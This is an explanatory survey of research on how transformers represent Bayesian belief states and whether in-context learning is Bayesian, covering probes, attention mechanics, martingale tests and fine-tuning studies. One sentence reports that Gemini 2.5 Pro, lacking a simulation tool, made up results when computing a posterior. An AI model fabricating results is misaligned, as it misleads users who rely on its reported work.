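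An observer who knows these matrices but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state η, a list with one probability for each hidden state. When token *x* arrives, the observer multiplies the list by that token's matrix and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum(ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

This is Bayes' rule. The entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾ are the joint probabilities of the token and each new state, and their sum is the probability the observer assigned to the token before seeing it.

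*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the update with the Zero-One-Random process, which cycles through the states S0, S1 and SR. It emits 0 in S0, 1 in S1, and either bit with equal probability in SR. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a belief of 1/3 for each state. Suppose the first token is 0. The process was either in S0 and is now in S1, or in SR and is now in S0. The probability of starting in S0 and emitting 0 is 1/3, and the probability of starting in SR and emitting 0 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives a new belief of 2/3 for S1 and 1/3 for S0. The table continues the calculation.

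| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Three of the four beliefs give the same 50/50 prediction for the next token, but they differ about the token after it. If a 1 follows "01", the process must be in S0 and the next token must be 0, whereas if a 1 follows "10", the process must be in SR and the next token is random. A predictor that kept only the 50/50 forecast could not distinguish these cases.

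### A fractal in the residual stream

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues call the arrangement of the points an observer can reach the belief-state geometry. They first tested it on a process called Mess3, which has three states and the tokens A, B and C. In their version, the process stays in its state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. It then emits the token for its current state 85% of the time and each of the other two 7.5% of the time.

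From an even prior, an A raises the belief in the first state to 0.85. A second A raises it to 0.975, while a B after the first A lowers it to 0.36 and raises the belief in the second state to 0.59. Each token maps the whole triangle of beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy, and the next token does the same to the copies. The reachable beliefs therefore form a fractal, with smaller versions of the same shape inside the larger one.

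The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, and read up to 10 tokens. Shai and colleagues trained it only to predict the next token. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the activations, across all possible inputs. When they plotted the predictions from the last layer, the fractal appeared, including much of its fine detail.

A regression on 64 variables might produce an impressive picture by accident, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell along with the network's loss. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and applied it to the other 80%, the fractal still appeared, with similar error. When they shuffled the beliefs, pairing each activation with the belief for some other input, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

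These controls show that the network carries the information, but for Mess3 this is less surprising than it looks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that beliefs about this process are linearly equivalent to next-token probabilities. With the numbers above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in the first state). A network that linearly represented only the next-token probabilities would therefore show the same fractal. A transformer would not automatically represent them linearly, though, because its last step computes the logarithms of the probabilities linearly, not the probabilities themselves.

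### Beliefs that share a next-token prediction

The stronger test used the Random-Random-XOR process, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. No pair of tokens is correlated, so a predictor has to use at least three at a time and determine where each group of three begins. The process has five hidden states, and an observer can reach 36 different beliefs about them, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token.

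Shai and colleagues fitted the same regression and measured the distance between each pair of beliefs as the network represented them. These distances matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched those between the next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The comparison somewhat favours beliefs, because the regression was fitted to reproduce them. But a regression can separate two beliefs only if the activations differ between them, so the network must have kept information that it did not need for its next prediction.

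The geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one vector, not in the final layer or any other single layer. If two beliefs give the same next-token prediction, the network can merge them before the output without increasing the loss at that position, and later positions can still use information from earlier layers. No single layer therefore needs to represent the whole belief. The longer vector also gives the regression several times as many inputs, so some improvement would be expected anyway.

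A transformer does not have to store beliefs in this form. A recurrent network must carry everything it remembers from one step to the next in a single state, and a theorem shows that the best possible prediction requires this state to contain all the information from the past that bears on the future. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, and Shai and colleagues treat the corresponding claim about its layers as a hypothesis that their results support. They also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the Random-Random-XOR task perfectly even though its beliefs are not linearly readable. The linear form is therefore one of several possible codes, and its appearance is an empirical finding about trained networks rather than a consequence of good prediction.

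### How attention approximates the update

The belief update is recursive, since each new belief depends on the one before it, but an attention step combines information from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) investigated how a single-layer transformer handles this mismatch.

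They proposed that attention computes the best estimate available if every token has to contribute separately. Write π for the belief before any tokens and *z* for the token at position *s*. The constrained belief at position *d* is then

π + Σₛ [P(state at *d* | *z* at *s*) − π]

where the sum covers all positions up to *d*. Each term is the correction that one token would justify on its own. For Mess3, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the correction from a token *n* places back shrinks by a factor of (1 − 3x)ⁿ, because the process may have moved since then.

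They trained one network on a process with x = 0.15 that emits its state's own token 60% of the time. A single A raises the belief in the first state from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. An A one place further back adds 0.55 × 0.267. The table compares these sums with the exact posterior for runs of the same token.

| Tokens seen | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
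| A, A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A, A, A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.872 | 0.808 |
| A very long run of As | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum is a good approximation at first but becomes an overestimate as tokens accumulate, because it doesn't account for what earlier tokens have already established. It can even exceed 1, which no probability can. With the more informative tokens of the 2024 experiment, two As would give 1.29. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the formula matched their networks closely when the process emitted its state's own token 20% to 60% of the time, and less closely outside that range.

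In the trained network, the vectors that attention moved between positions pointed in three directions, one for each token, like the corners of the belief triangle. The attention weights depended almost entirely on the distance between positions and fell off as (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The researchers noticed this decay before they worked out the full theory, which also predicted relations between the weights, the vectors and the token codes. Nearly all of these predictions held. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained beliefs rather than the true ones. The MLP then stretched and compressed this fractal into the correct belief-state geometry.

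The theory also predicts when one attention head is not enough. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer. If *x* is greater than 1/3, the process is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay, and 1 − 3*x* is negative. A token one place back is then evidence against its state, a token two places back is weaker evidence for it, and the sign keeps alternating as the evidence weakens. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce the alternating signs. In the experiments, networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. With a second head, the network reproduced the alternating pattern by using vectors that pointed in opposite directions.

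This is better evidence about the algorithm than a successful probe, because it concerns the weights and explains a failure as well as a success. The network's final activations approximate the posterior, but the network does not compute them by applying Bayes' rule one token at a time. The account covers only single-layer networks trained on one family of processes, and it does not explain how the MLP makes its correction.

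### Several hidden processes at once

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that for something as complicated as a board game or natural language, a belief state would contain more probabilities than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model would have to compress it. The model could do this by keeping separate beliefs about separate processes. Five three-state processes running side by side have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief about them has 242 free numbers. If the beliefs about the five processes are independent of one another, five lists with two free numbers each contain the same information in 10.

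*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) later tested which of these a transformer learns. The study combined three Mess3 processes with two of a more general type, whose three-number state need not be a list of probabilities. Each combination of the five outputs became one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. A linear regression recovered the correct state of every process. Accounting for 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The joint beliefs would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 dimensions, but networks with 480 also tended toward the lower-dimensional representation.

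To find where the transformer represented each process, the researchers varied one process's output while holding the others fixed, and recorded which directions in the activations changed. At first the five sets of directions overlapped heavily. By the end of training, the two main directions for each process were nearly perpendicular to those for the others. The separation began in the learned token embeddings, before any attention or MLP step.

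They then made the shorter code inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. A replaced token carries no information about any of the five processes. Because the observer cannot tell which tokens were replaced, its beliefs about the processes become correlated, and separate lists do not record that correlation. At every noise level tested, the networks still came to use about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was high, they later used more dimensions and predicted better.

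Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards splitting the world into parts. The order of events during training fits this conclusion, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that separate beliefs remove most of the loss and gradient descent makes the largest gains first. Counting dimensions could also miss a correlation between two processes that affects the output but accounts for little variance. In these experiments, the state of each process corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its own next output, so the results, unlike those of the Random-Random-XOR experiment, cannot distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions.

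The result partly fits the feature description, because each process has its own subspace, which resembles a feature that can be removed or changed by itself. Within a subspace, however, the directions are not perpendicular, and their angles carry meaning because nearby points stand for similar predictions. In superposition, by contrast, directions overlap because the network has too few dimensions to keep them perpendicular, and the overlap causes interference. As with the circle for the days of the week, a dictionary that listed the directions separately would not show that they belong together.

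### Processes that respond to each other

In the simplest version of that experiment, the five processes did not react to one another. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied "agents" that do. An agent is a hidden Markov model that also receives inputs. In a typical pair, each agent's output determines which of several sets of transition probabilities the other uses next. A transformer receives both outputs and has to predict the next pair of outputs.

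If the two beliefs start out independent, they stay independent despite this loop, because the observer sees everything that passes between the agents. Once those symbols are known, the hidden state of one agent gives no further information about the hidden state of the other. For a pair made of a Mess3 agent and an agent with two states, separate beliefs need 5 numbers, compared with 11 for a joint belief. Linear probes recovered both beliefs from the trained network with an R² of at least 0.992.

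Separate beliefs take fewer numbers to represent than a joint belief, and the difference grows quickly with the number of agents. In a ring of three Mess3 agents, where each passes its output to the next, separate beliefs need 24 numbers (8 per agent), while a joint belief needs 728. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the network was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs.

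Ehrlich and colleagues also predicted that hiding one agent's outputs would make the network's task more complex. The observer must then consider every symbol the hidden agent might have sent, and each possibility affects the beliefs about both agents, so those beliefs no longer separate. For pairs of agents with five states each, the correct beliefs covered about 8 dimensions when both outputs were visible and about 22 when one was hidden. The trained networks used 16 dimensions on average in the first case and 27 or 28 in the second. In all ten comparisons, the network used more dimensions when one agent's outputs were hidden. The difference appeared at the 95% and 99% variance thresholds but not at 80%.

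The same paper proves that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. Because such a description always exists, it is no evidence that a network has detected agents in its data. Similarly, any logistic unit can be described as Bayesian in some imaginary world. Experiments can test whether the network's activations follow one particular division of the process into agents. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which division a transformer would learn when several would work.

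### What a successful probe leaves open

Fixing the hidden process before training partly answers the objection that almost anything can be described as if it were Bayesian. The answer is incomplete because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same tokens. If we split one state into two that behave identically, for example, no observer can learn which of the two the process is in. Shai and colleagues therefore expect a network to represent beliefs about the smallest model that generates the data. This convention is sensible, but it means that the hidden states are partly a choice of description.

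A harder problem is that a good predictor has to preserve the relevant information, so a probe may compute the belief from information that the network never combined. Abdullah X examined this possibility in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), using two-layer transformers and a process with four hidden states and six tokens. The tokens revealed the state clearly in an easy version, less clearly in a medium version and hardly at all in a hard one. Every trained network came within 0.02 of the ideal loss per token. Linear probes then estimated the beliefs from the trained network, from a network with the same architecture but random weights, and directly from the last four tokens. The table gives each probe's error as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

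| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made no reliable difference, and the four tokens alone did at least as well as the network. The probes on the trained network had R² values between 0.78 and 0.93, which would look like strong evidence without the other two columns. An untrained transformer already mixes recent tokens into its residual stream, and in these processes the belief depends mostly on recent tokens.

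Ehrlich and colleagues found something similar. In one of their loops, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before any training and at least 0.998 after it. Across their two main loops, training reduced the unexplained variance by a factor of between 40 and 280. In the 2024 work, the Mess3 fractal appeared gradually during training, which also shows that training adds something. The most reasonable reading is that the architecture produces a rough version of the belief without training, and that the evidence for learning is the added detail. A high R² is therefore of little use without the value for an untrained network as a comparison.

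The researchers have replied to some of these concerns. The 2024 paper states that it showed that the network represents beliefs, but did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. The work on constrained updating partly answers that question for one-layer networks, and other experiments have tested whether networks use their beliefs.

### Changing a network's belief

Ehrlich and colleagues carried out the test that the inferential description calls for. They replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, left the belief about the other agent alone, and compared the new output with what Bayes' rule gives for that combination. They measured how much of the distance between the original output and this target the change covered:

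1 − KL(edited output, target) / KL(original output, target)

The result was about 98% for the loop of a Mess3 agent and a two-state agent. Blending the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions that also closely followed Bayes' rule, so the network had not simply memorised an output for each belief it had met.

The experimenters report that moving the activations along the probes' directions sometimes had little effect on the output. They had to fit a regression the other way round, from beliefs to activations, to find the directions in which the activations move when the belief changes. The two sets of directions were nearly perpendicular. The same difference between the directions used to read a belief and those used to change it can mislead researchers who try to steer a network with a probe.

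The method was less successful in two loops where the Mess3 agent interacted with another kind of two-state process. In three of the four tests, the changes covered only 69% to 90% of the distance to the target. In the fourth, the result was −41%, meaning the edited output was further from the target than the original. Ehrlich and colleagues have no explanation yet, and overlap between the two agents' directions does not account for it.

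X grouped activations into four clusters, one for each hidden state, and swapped activations between inputs. Swapping in an activation from a different cluster changed the output more than swapping in one from the same cluster, by 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard one. Some of this decline is expected, since a hidden state that is hard to infer from the tokens also makes little difference to the next token. The decline still limits how far the network can be described as a machine that moves between four internal states.

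Both experiments changed the activations after the last layer, where the only remaining step converts activations into token probabilities. They therefore show that the output depends on the belief in the right way, but not that the network updates its belief by using the belief at one position to compute the belief at the next. Testing that would require changing activations in an earlier layer and predicting the effect on later positions.

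Balcells and colleagues moved from small networks to six existing open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters, in the form "F Q V F Q", generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. They chose processes that the language models could learn to predict well from the prompt alone, and designed 30 of them to be unlikely to occur in the training data. In the last 5,000 positions, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed.

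Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, typically predicted only about as well as a model that looks back three to five tokens. Since four tokens were enough to estimate beliefs in X's small processes, memory of recent tokens might explain much of the probes' success. Balcells and colleagues therefore compared the beliefs decoded from activations with what could be recovered from next-token probabilities alone. The activations contained extra information for the processes where the theory predicts it, and none for Mess3, where beliefs and next-token probabilities are equivalent.

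They also intervened on the directions the probes had found. The models predicted about as well as before when given the correct belief in these directions, but much worse when given an unrelated one. In most cases, a separately trained readout from the activations predicted the process better than the model's own output did, so these models seem to hold more information about the hidden state than they use.

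## In-context learning and the question whether language models are Bayesian

Balcells and colleagues gave language models long sequences of letters generated by a hidden process, and the models learned to predict the letters without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In a more familiar case, a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, and the model translates the next word without being told to. The inferential description explains this easily, since the examples are evidence about a hidden task. The explanation is harder to confirm, because rival accounts often predict the same output.

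### Three accounts of in-context learning

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model infers a latent concept, such as a topic or a format, that runs through the whole prompt. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the continuation and *c* the concept, the ideal prediction is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) p(c | x)

where the sum covers all concepts. Each example changes the probabilities p(c | x), so the concepts that fit the examples best come to dominate the prediction. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on text from a mixture of hidden Markov models. The networks learned from examples in a prompt, although their training text did not consist of such prompts.

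According to a second account, the forward pass carries out a learning algorithm. Two groups, led by Johannes von Oswald and Ekin Akyürek, tested this in 2022 with transformers that receive input-output pairs from an unknown linear function and predict the output for a new input. Suppose the function is y = wx. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from w = 0 with step size η, gives

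w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

The prediction for a new input *x* is then

wx = η[(x₁x)y₁ + (x₂x)y₂ + …]

The prediction from the gradient step is a sum of the earlier outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. An attention step without the usual normalisation of its attention weights computes the same kind of sum. Von Oswald's group wrote down network weights that implement the gradient step, and found that trained one-layer networks made nearly the same predictions.

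Also in 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues attributed much of in-context learning to a simpler circuit, the induction head. This is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, a later "Marie" makes "Curie" more likely. These heads form during a short period early in training, when the models' use of long contexts also improves abruptly. Removing the heads from small models damaged this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

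All three accounts can describe the same computation. The gradient step above already matches inputs and copies outputs, as an induction head does more crudely. It can also equal a Bayesian estimate. If *w* has a normal prior centred on zero and the outputs contain normal noise, the posterior mean of *w* is

Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

where λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) with λ = 1, this is 8/6, or 1.33, and one gradient step with η = 1/6 gives the same answer. If the prompt contains each example twice, the posterior mean becomes 16/11, or 1.45, but a step of the same size gives 2.67. An experimenter can therefore separate these two accounts by varying the prompt, unless the network adjusts its step size or takes several steps. Akyürek's group found that large enough transformers converged on Bayesian estimates, which is compatible with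 their running a learning algorithm to get there.

The accounts' predictions differ more when data are scarce or the task is new. After a single A from an alphabet of four symbols, pure copying predicts another A with certainty, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives A a probability of 2/5 and each other symbol 1/5. Suppose instead that training included only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and that a prompt shows 60 red balls and 40 blue ones. Inference over the known tasks makes the first urn about a trillion times as probable as the second, so it predicts red with 80% probability. A general learning algorithm would predict red with about 60% probability.

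### The martingale test

Experimenters can test the Bayesian account without knowing the prior by using exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. On such data, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions they would make after each possible next outcome, weighted by that outcome's current probability.

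With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the probability of heads after *h* heads and *t* tails is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). After three heads and one tail, it is 4/6. Another head would raise it to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average is

4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 28/42 = 4/6

A series of estimates with this property is a martingale. An observer who expects the next toss to raise the estimate on average should already have raised it.

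An overconfident rule fails this test. Suppose it squares the Bayesian odds, so that 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1 and the present estimate is 0.8. The next estimate would be 0.862 after heads and 0.64 after tails. Weighted by the rule's own probabilities, these average 0.818, which is above the present 0.8, so the estimate drifts upwards for no reason.

Some rules pass the test without being Bayesian. One is a recency-weighted rule that starts at 0.5 and, after each toss, moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards 1 for heads or 0 for tails. If the estimate is *p*, the next one is 0.8p + 0.2 with probability *p* and 0.8p otherwise, which averages *p*. But the rule gives different estimates when the same tosses come in a different order, as the table shows.

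| Rule and order of tosses | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency-weighted: heads, heads, heads, tails | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.744 | 0.595 |
| Recency-weighted: tails, heads, heads, heads | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.616 | 0.693 |
| Bayesian: heads, heads, heads, tails | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| Bayesian: tails, heads, heads, heads | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.667 |

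A thorough test therefore has to check the effect of order as well as the average. Failing the order test is evidence against Bayesian prediction only if the predictor should ignore order. Someone who suspects that the coin's bias drifts should give recent tosses more weight, and would fail the order test while following Bayes' rule.

### Violations in pretrained models, success in small ones

In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes applied the martingale test to pretrained language models. They checked whether the models' predictions stayed the same on average as the models continued sequences of coin tosses, normally distributed numbers, and data from a synthetic diagnosis task in words. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.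 The violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data, but they don't alone show how far the predictions are from the correct ones. There is also little reason to expect that a list of heads and tails in a text comes from independent tosses.

Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra removed that uncertainty in 2025 with small tasks they called Bayesian wind tunnels, which have a known posterior and too many possible cases to memorise. In one task, a transformer is given part of a random one-to-one pairing of symbols and must predict the next partner. If five of 20 pairs are known, for example, each of the 15 remaining partners has a probability of 1/15. In the other task, the transformer tracks the state of a hidden Markov model. The transformers' predictions matched the correct posteriors to within about a thousandth of a bit, while multilayer perceptrons of similar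 size did far worse.

The two results are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues trained their networks on data from the same process that defined the correct posterior, and the loss was lowest when the outputs equalled that posterior. Their results show that transformers can learn to predict the correct posterior, but not that training on ordinary text teaches them to do so. In the pairing task, a network can also get the posterior without weighing any evidence, by excluding used symbols and giving the rest equal probability.

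### What order effects cost

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and measure how many bits of extra loss the deviations cause. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.8 for another. The average over both orders is exactly right, but using only one order adds an expected loss of 0.031 bits per prediction for the first or 0.041 for the second, an average of 0.036. The title refers to this difference between the average over orders and the answer for a single order.

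With 256 examples in the prompt, the open language model Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction on two-symbol sequences and 0.039 bits on four-symbol ones. The larger Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011 and 0.022 bits. The experimenters mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each prediction before scoring it, so the figures describe a slightly adjusted model. The figures are weak evidence for Bayesian prediction in particular, because most sensible prediction rules give similar predictions after 256 examples.

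Short prompts are more informative. With four examples from a four-symbol alphabet, Qwen2.5-7B's prediction, averaged over different orders of the examples, was 0.116 bits from a Bayesian reference and 0.76 bits closer to it than to the observed frequencies. This counts against pure copying, which assigns zero probability to symbols that have not appeared. But the model was almost as close to a rule that adds one to every count before calculating frequencies. That rule is Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior, so a copying circuit with a little smoothing could produce the same result.

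Chlon and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the counts. They transplanted part of its activations from one sequence into another with different counts, which moved the output 85% to 88% of the way towards the first sequence's output. Random substitutes of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore uses something close to the summary a Bayesian would need, whichever rule it applies to it.

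Most of the order effect came from the model's information about position. Giving every example the same position labels reduced the variance due to order by a factor of about 21 and raised the loss slightly. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, so a model that ignored order would fail at tasks where order matters. On exam questions with eight worked examples, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over 16 orders reduced its loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and made no clear difference to its accuracy.

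### Stated probabilities, with and without reasoning

Researchers can also test the probabilities that models state outright. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether the stated numbers obey the rules of probability. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, anyone who buys a bet on each at those prices pays 1.10 and gets back 1, whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

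The questions were about future events, such as a film's rating. When the experimenters asked about related events in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Having the earlier numbers in the conversation seems to keep the later ones consistent, so the coherence may depend more on that text than on a stable set of beliefs in the weights.

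The main experiments tested how models update their probabilities in two tasks. In ProteinWorld, an invented classification task, a model receives a prior over eight protein classes, a full description of how each class produces measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. Bayes' rule then determines the correct posterior. The second task, a version of Twenty Questions about animals, has no external posterior, so the experimenters compared a model's probabilities with those implied by its own judgements of how well each animal fits each answer.

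When models had to answer immediately, their probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones in both tasks. The average probability they gave to the true answer fell more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian agent's.

Models that reasoned in writing first did much better. Their posteriors in the simpler version of ProteinWorld were almost exact, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. In Twenty Questions, the same model stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the posterior has no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run a simulation, it made up results or used approximations that were too rough. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

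The finding that models generally violate Bayes' rule therefore applies mainly to answers given without reasoning. The successes with reasoning support a different claim from Xie and colleagues'. A model that writes out Bayes' rule and substitutes numbers is applying a formula it knows. This does not show that its activations encode a posterior when it predicts a single token. ProteinWorld also supplies the prior and the likelihoods, whereas in ordinary in-context learning a model has to learn them from its training data.

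### Bayesian with respect to which prior?

In the example of the two urns, 80% and 60% were both Bayesian answers, but they followed from different priors. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used this difference to explain in-context learning in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on a fixed number of urns, linear functions or labelled items, and compared the networks with two ideal predictors. For the urns, the memorising predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the urns in the training set, while the generalising predictor assumes that all proportions of the colours are equally likely before the prompt is taken into account.

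Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalising one. With intermediate numbers of tasks, a network first generalised and later memorised, although the set of tasks stayed the same.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between fit and complexity. After *N* training steps, the log-odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

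γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here ΔL is how much memorising reduces the loss on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' outputs. The logistic function turns the log-odds into a weight for the memorising predictor, and the generalising predictor gets the remaining weight. The predicted output is the weighted average of the two predictors' outputs.

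Early in training the first term is small, so the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. As evidence accumulates, the memorising predictor's better fit outweighs its complexity. A list of many urns takes more space than a general rule, so the switch comes later when there are more tasks. If α is 0.5 and ΔL stays the same, doubling the complexity term quadruples the training time before the switch.

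The formula fitted the networks closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorisation grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represented by a smaller penalty on complexity.

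The researchers conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. This answers earlier claims that a generalising network is non-Bayesian because it ignores the actual set of training tasks. It also raises the as-if objection again, since almost any predictor is optimal under some assumptions. The objection is somewhat weaker here because three constants per setting had to account for many training runs, including conditions not used to fit them. But the account considers only two predictors, and the main comparisons use sequences from the training tasks. The weight on each predictor also depends only on training, whereas a full Bayesian would revise it based on the prompt as well.

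### A theorem about the best possible predictor

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, start from a property of squared error. The average error of any predictor splits into two parts:

error = (squared distance from the Bayesian prediction) + (posterior variance)

Suppose that, given the examples in the prompt, the correct answer is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The Bayesian prediction is 0.7. A model that predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, of which 0.04 comes from its distance to 0.7 and 0.21 from the remaining uncertainty. Better training can reduce the first part but not the second, which only more examples in the prompt can reduce.

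The identity holds for every model, however bad, so it can't establish that a given model is Bayesian. For that, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the first part becomes small in one class of transformers after enough training. Apart from constants and logarithms, their upper limit is

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where *m* is the number of features the network learns, *N* the number of training prompts and *p* the number of examples in each. The dimension of an example is *d*, and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the examples. More features allow a closer approximation but take more data to learn.

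The transformers in this theorem attend equally to every example, so the order of the examples cannot affect their predictions. This design rules out the failure that Falck and colleagues looked for. Wakayama and Suzuki also trained an ordinary GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. A formula with both *p* and *N* explained 91% of the variance in the model's distance from the Bayesian prediction, while formulas with only one of them explained 3% or less. After a few examples, the model predicted almost as well as an ideal predictor given the type of function in advance. The theory predicts this because the posterior probability of the wrong type falls exponentially with the number of examples.

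### Training a language model on Bayesian answers

If ordinary training doesn't make a language model Bayesian, researchers can train it to imitate a Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines flight-recommendation models from earlier work by Linlu Qiu and colleagues. In each of five rounds, the model chooses among three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. One version of Gemma-2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong, and another on the users' true choices.

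The table compares the two versions. Agreement is the share of recommendations that match the Bayesian assistant's. The probe error is a KL divergence, so lower is better. For the third row, the experimenters replaced the model's belief about the user with a different one and compared its recommendations with those the new belief implies. They gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not.

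| Measure | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Lowest probe error for the belief after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Balanced agreement after a change of belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when a formula turns decoded beliefs into recommendations | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The first row favours the Bayesian-trained model because its training rewarded this agreement. An exact formula applied to the beliefs decoded from this model did only slightly better than the model itself (0.86 against 0.84). For the other model, the formula raised agreement from 0.69 to 0.78, so that model held useful information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect. When Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model into the other one, its score in the third row rose from 0.52 to 0.61, so better beliefs explain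 only part of the gap.

Changing a belief required intervening across eight layers and more than 30 tokens, because changes at a single place had no effect. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the experimenters restricted attention to the connections needed to update one round at a time, and to 0.68 when they kept only those needed to combine all the evidence at once. Neither set of connections accounts for the full performance, but the second comes closer. Combining the evidence at once resembles what happened in the one-layer networks of Piotrowski and colleagues, where attention added up separate corrections from all earlier tokens.

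### Context as evidence and steering as a prior

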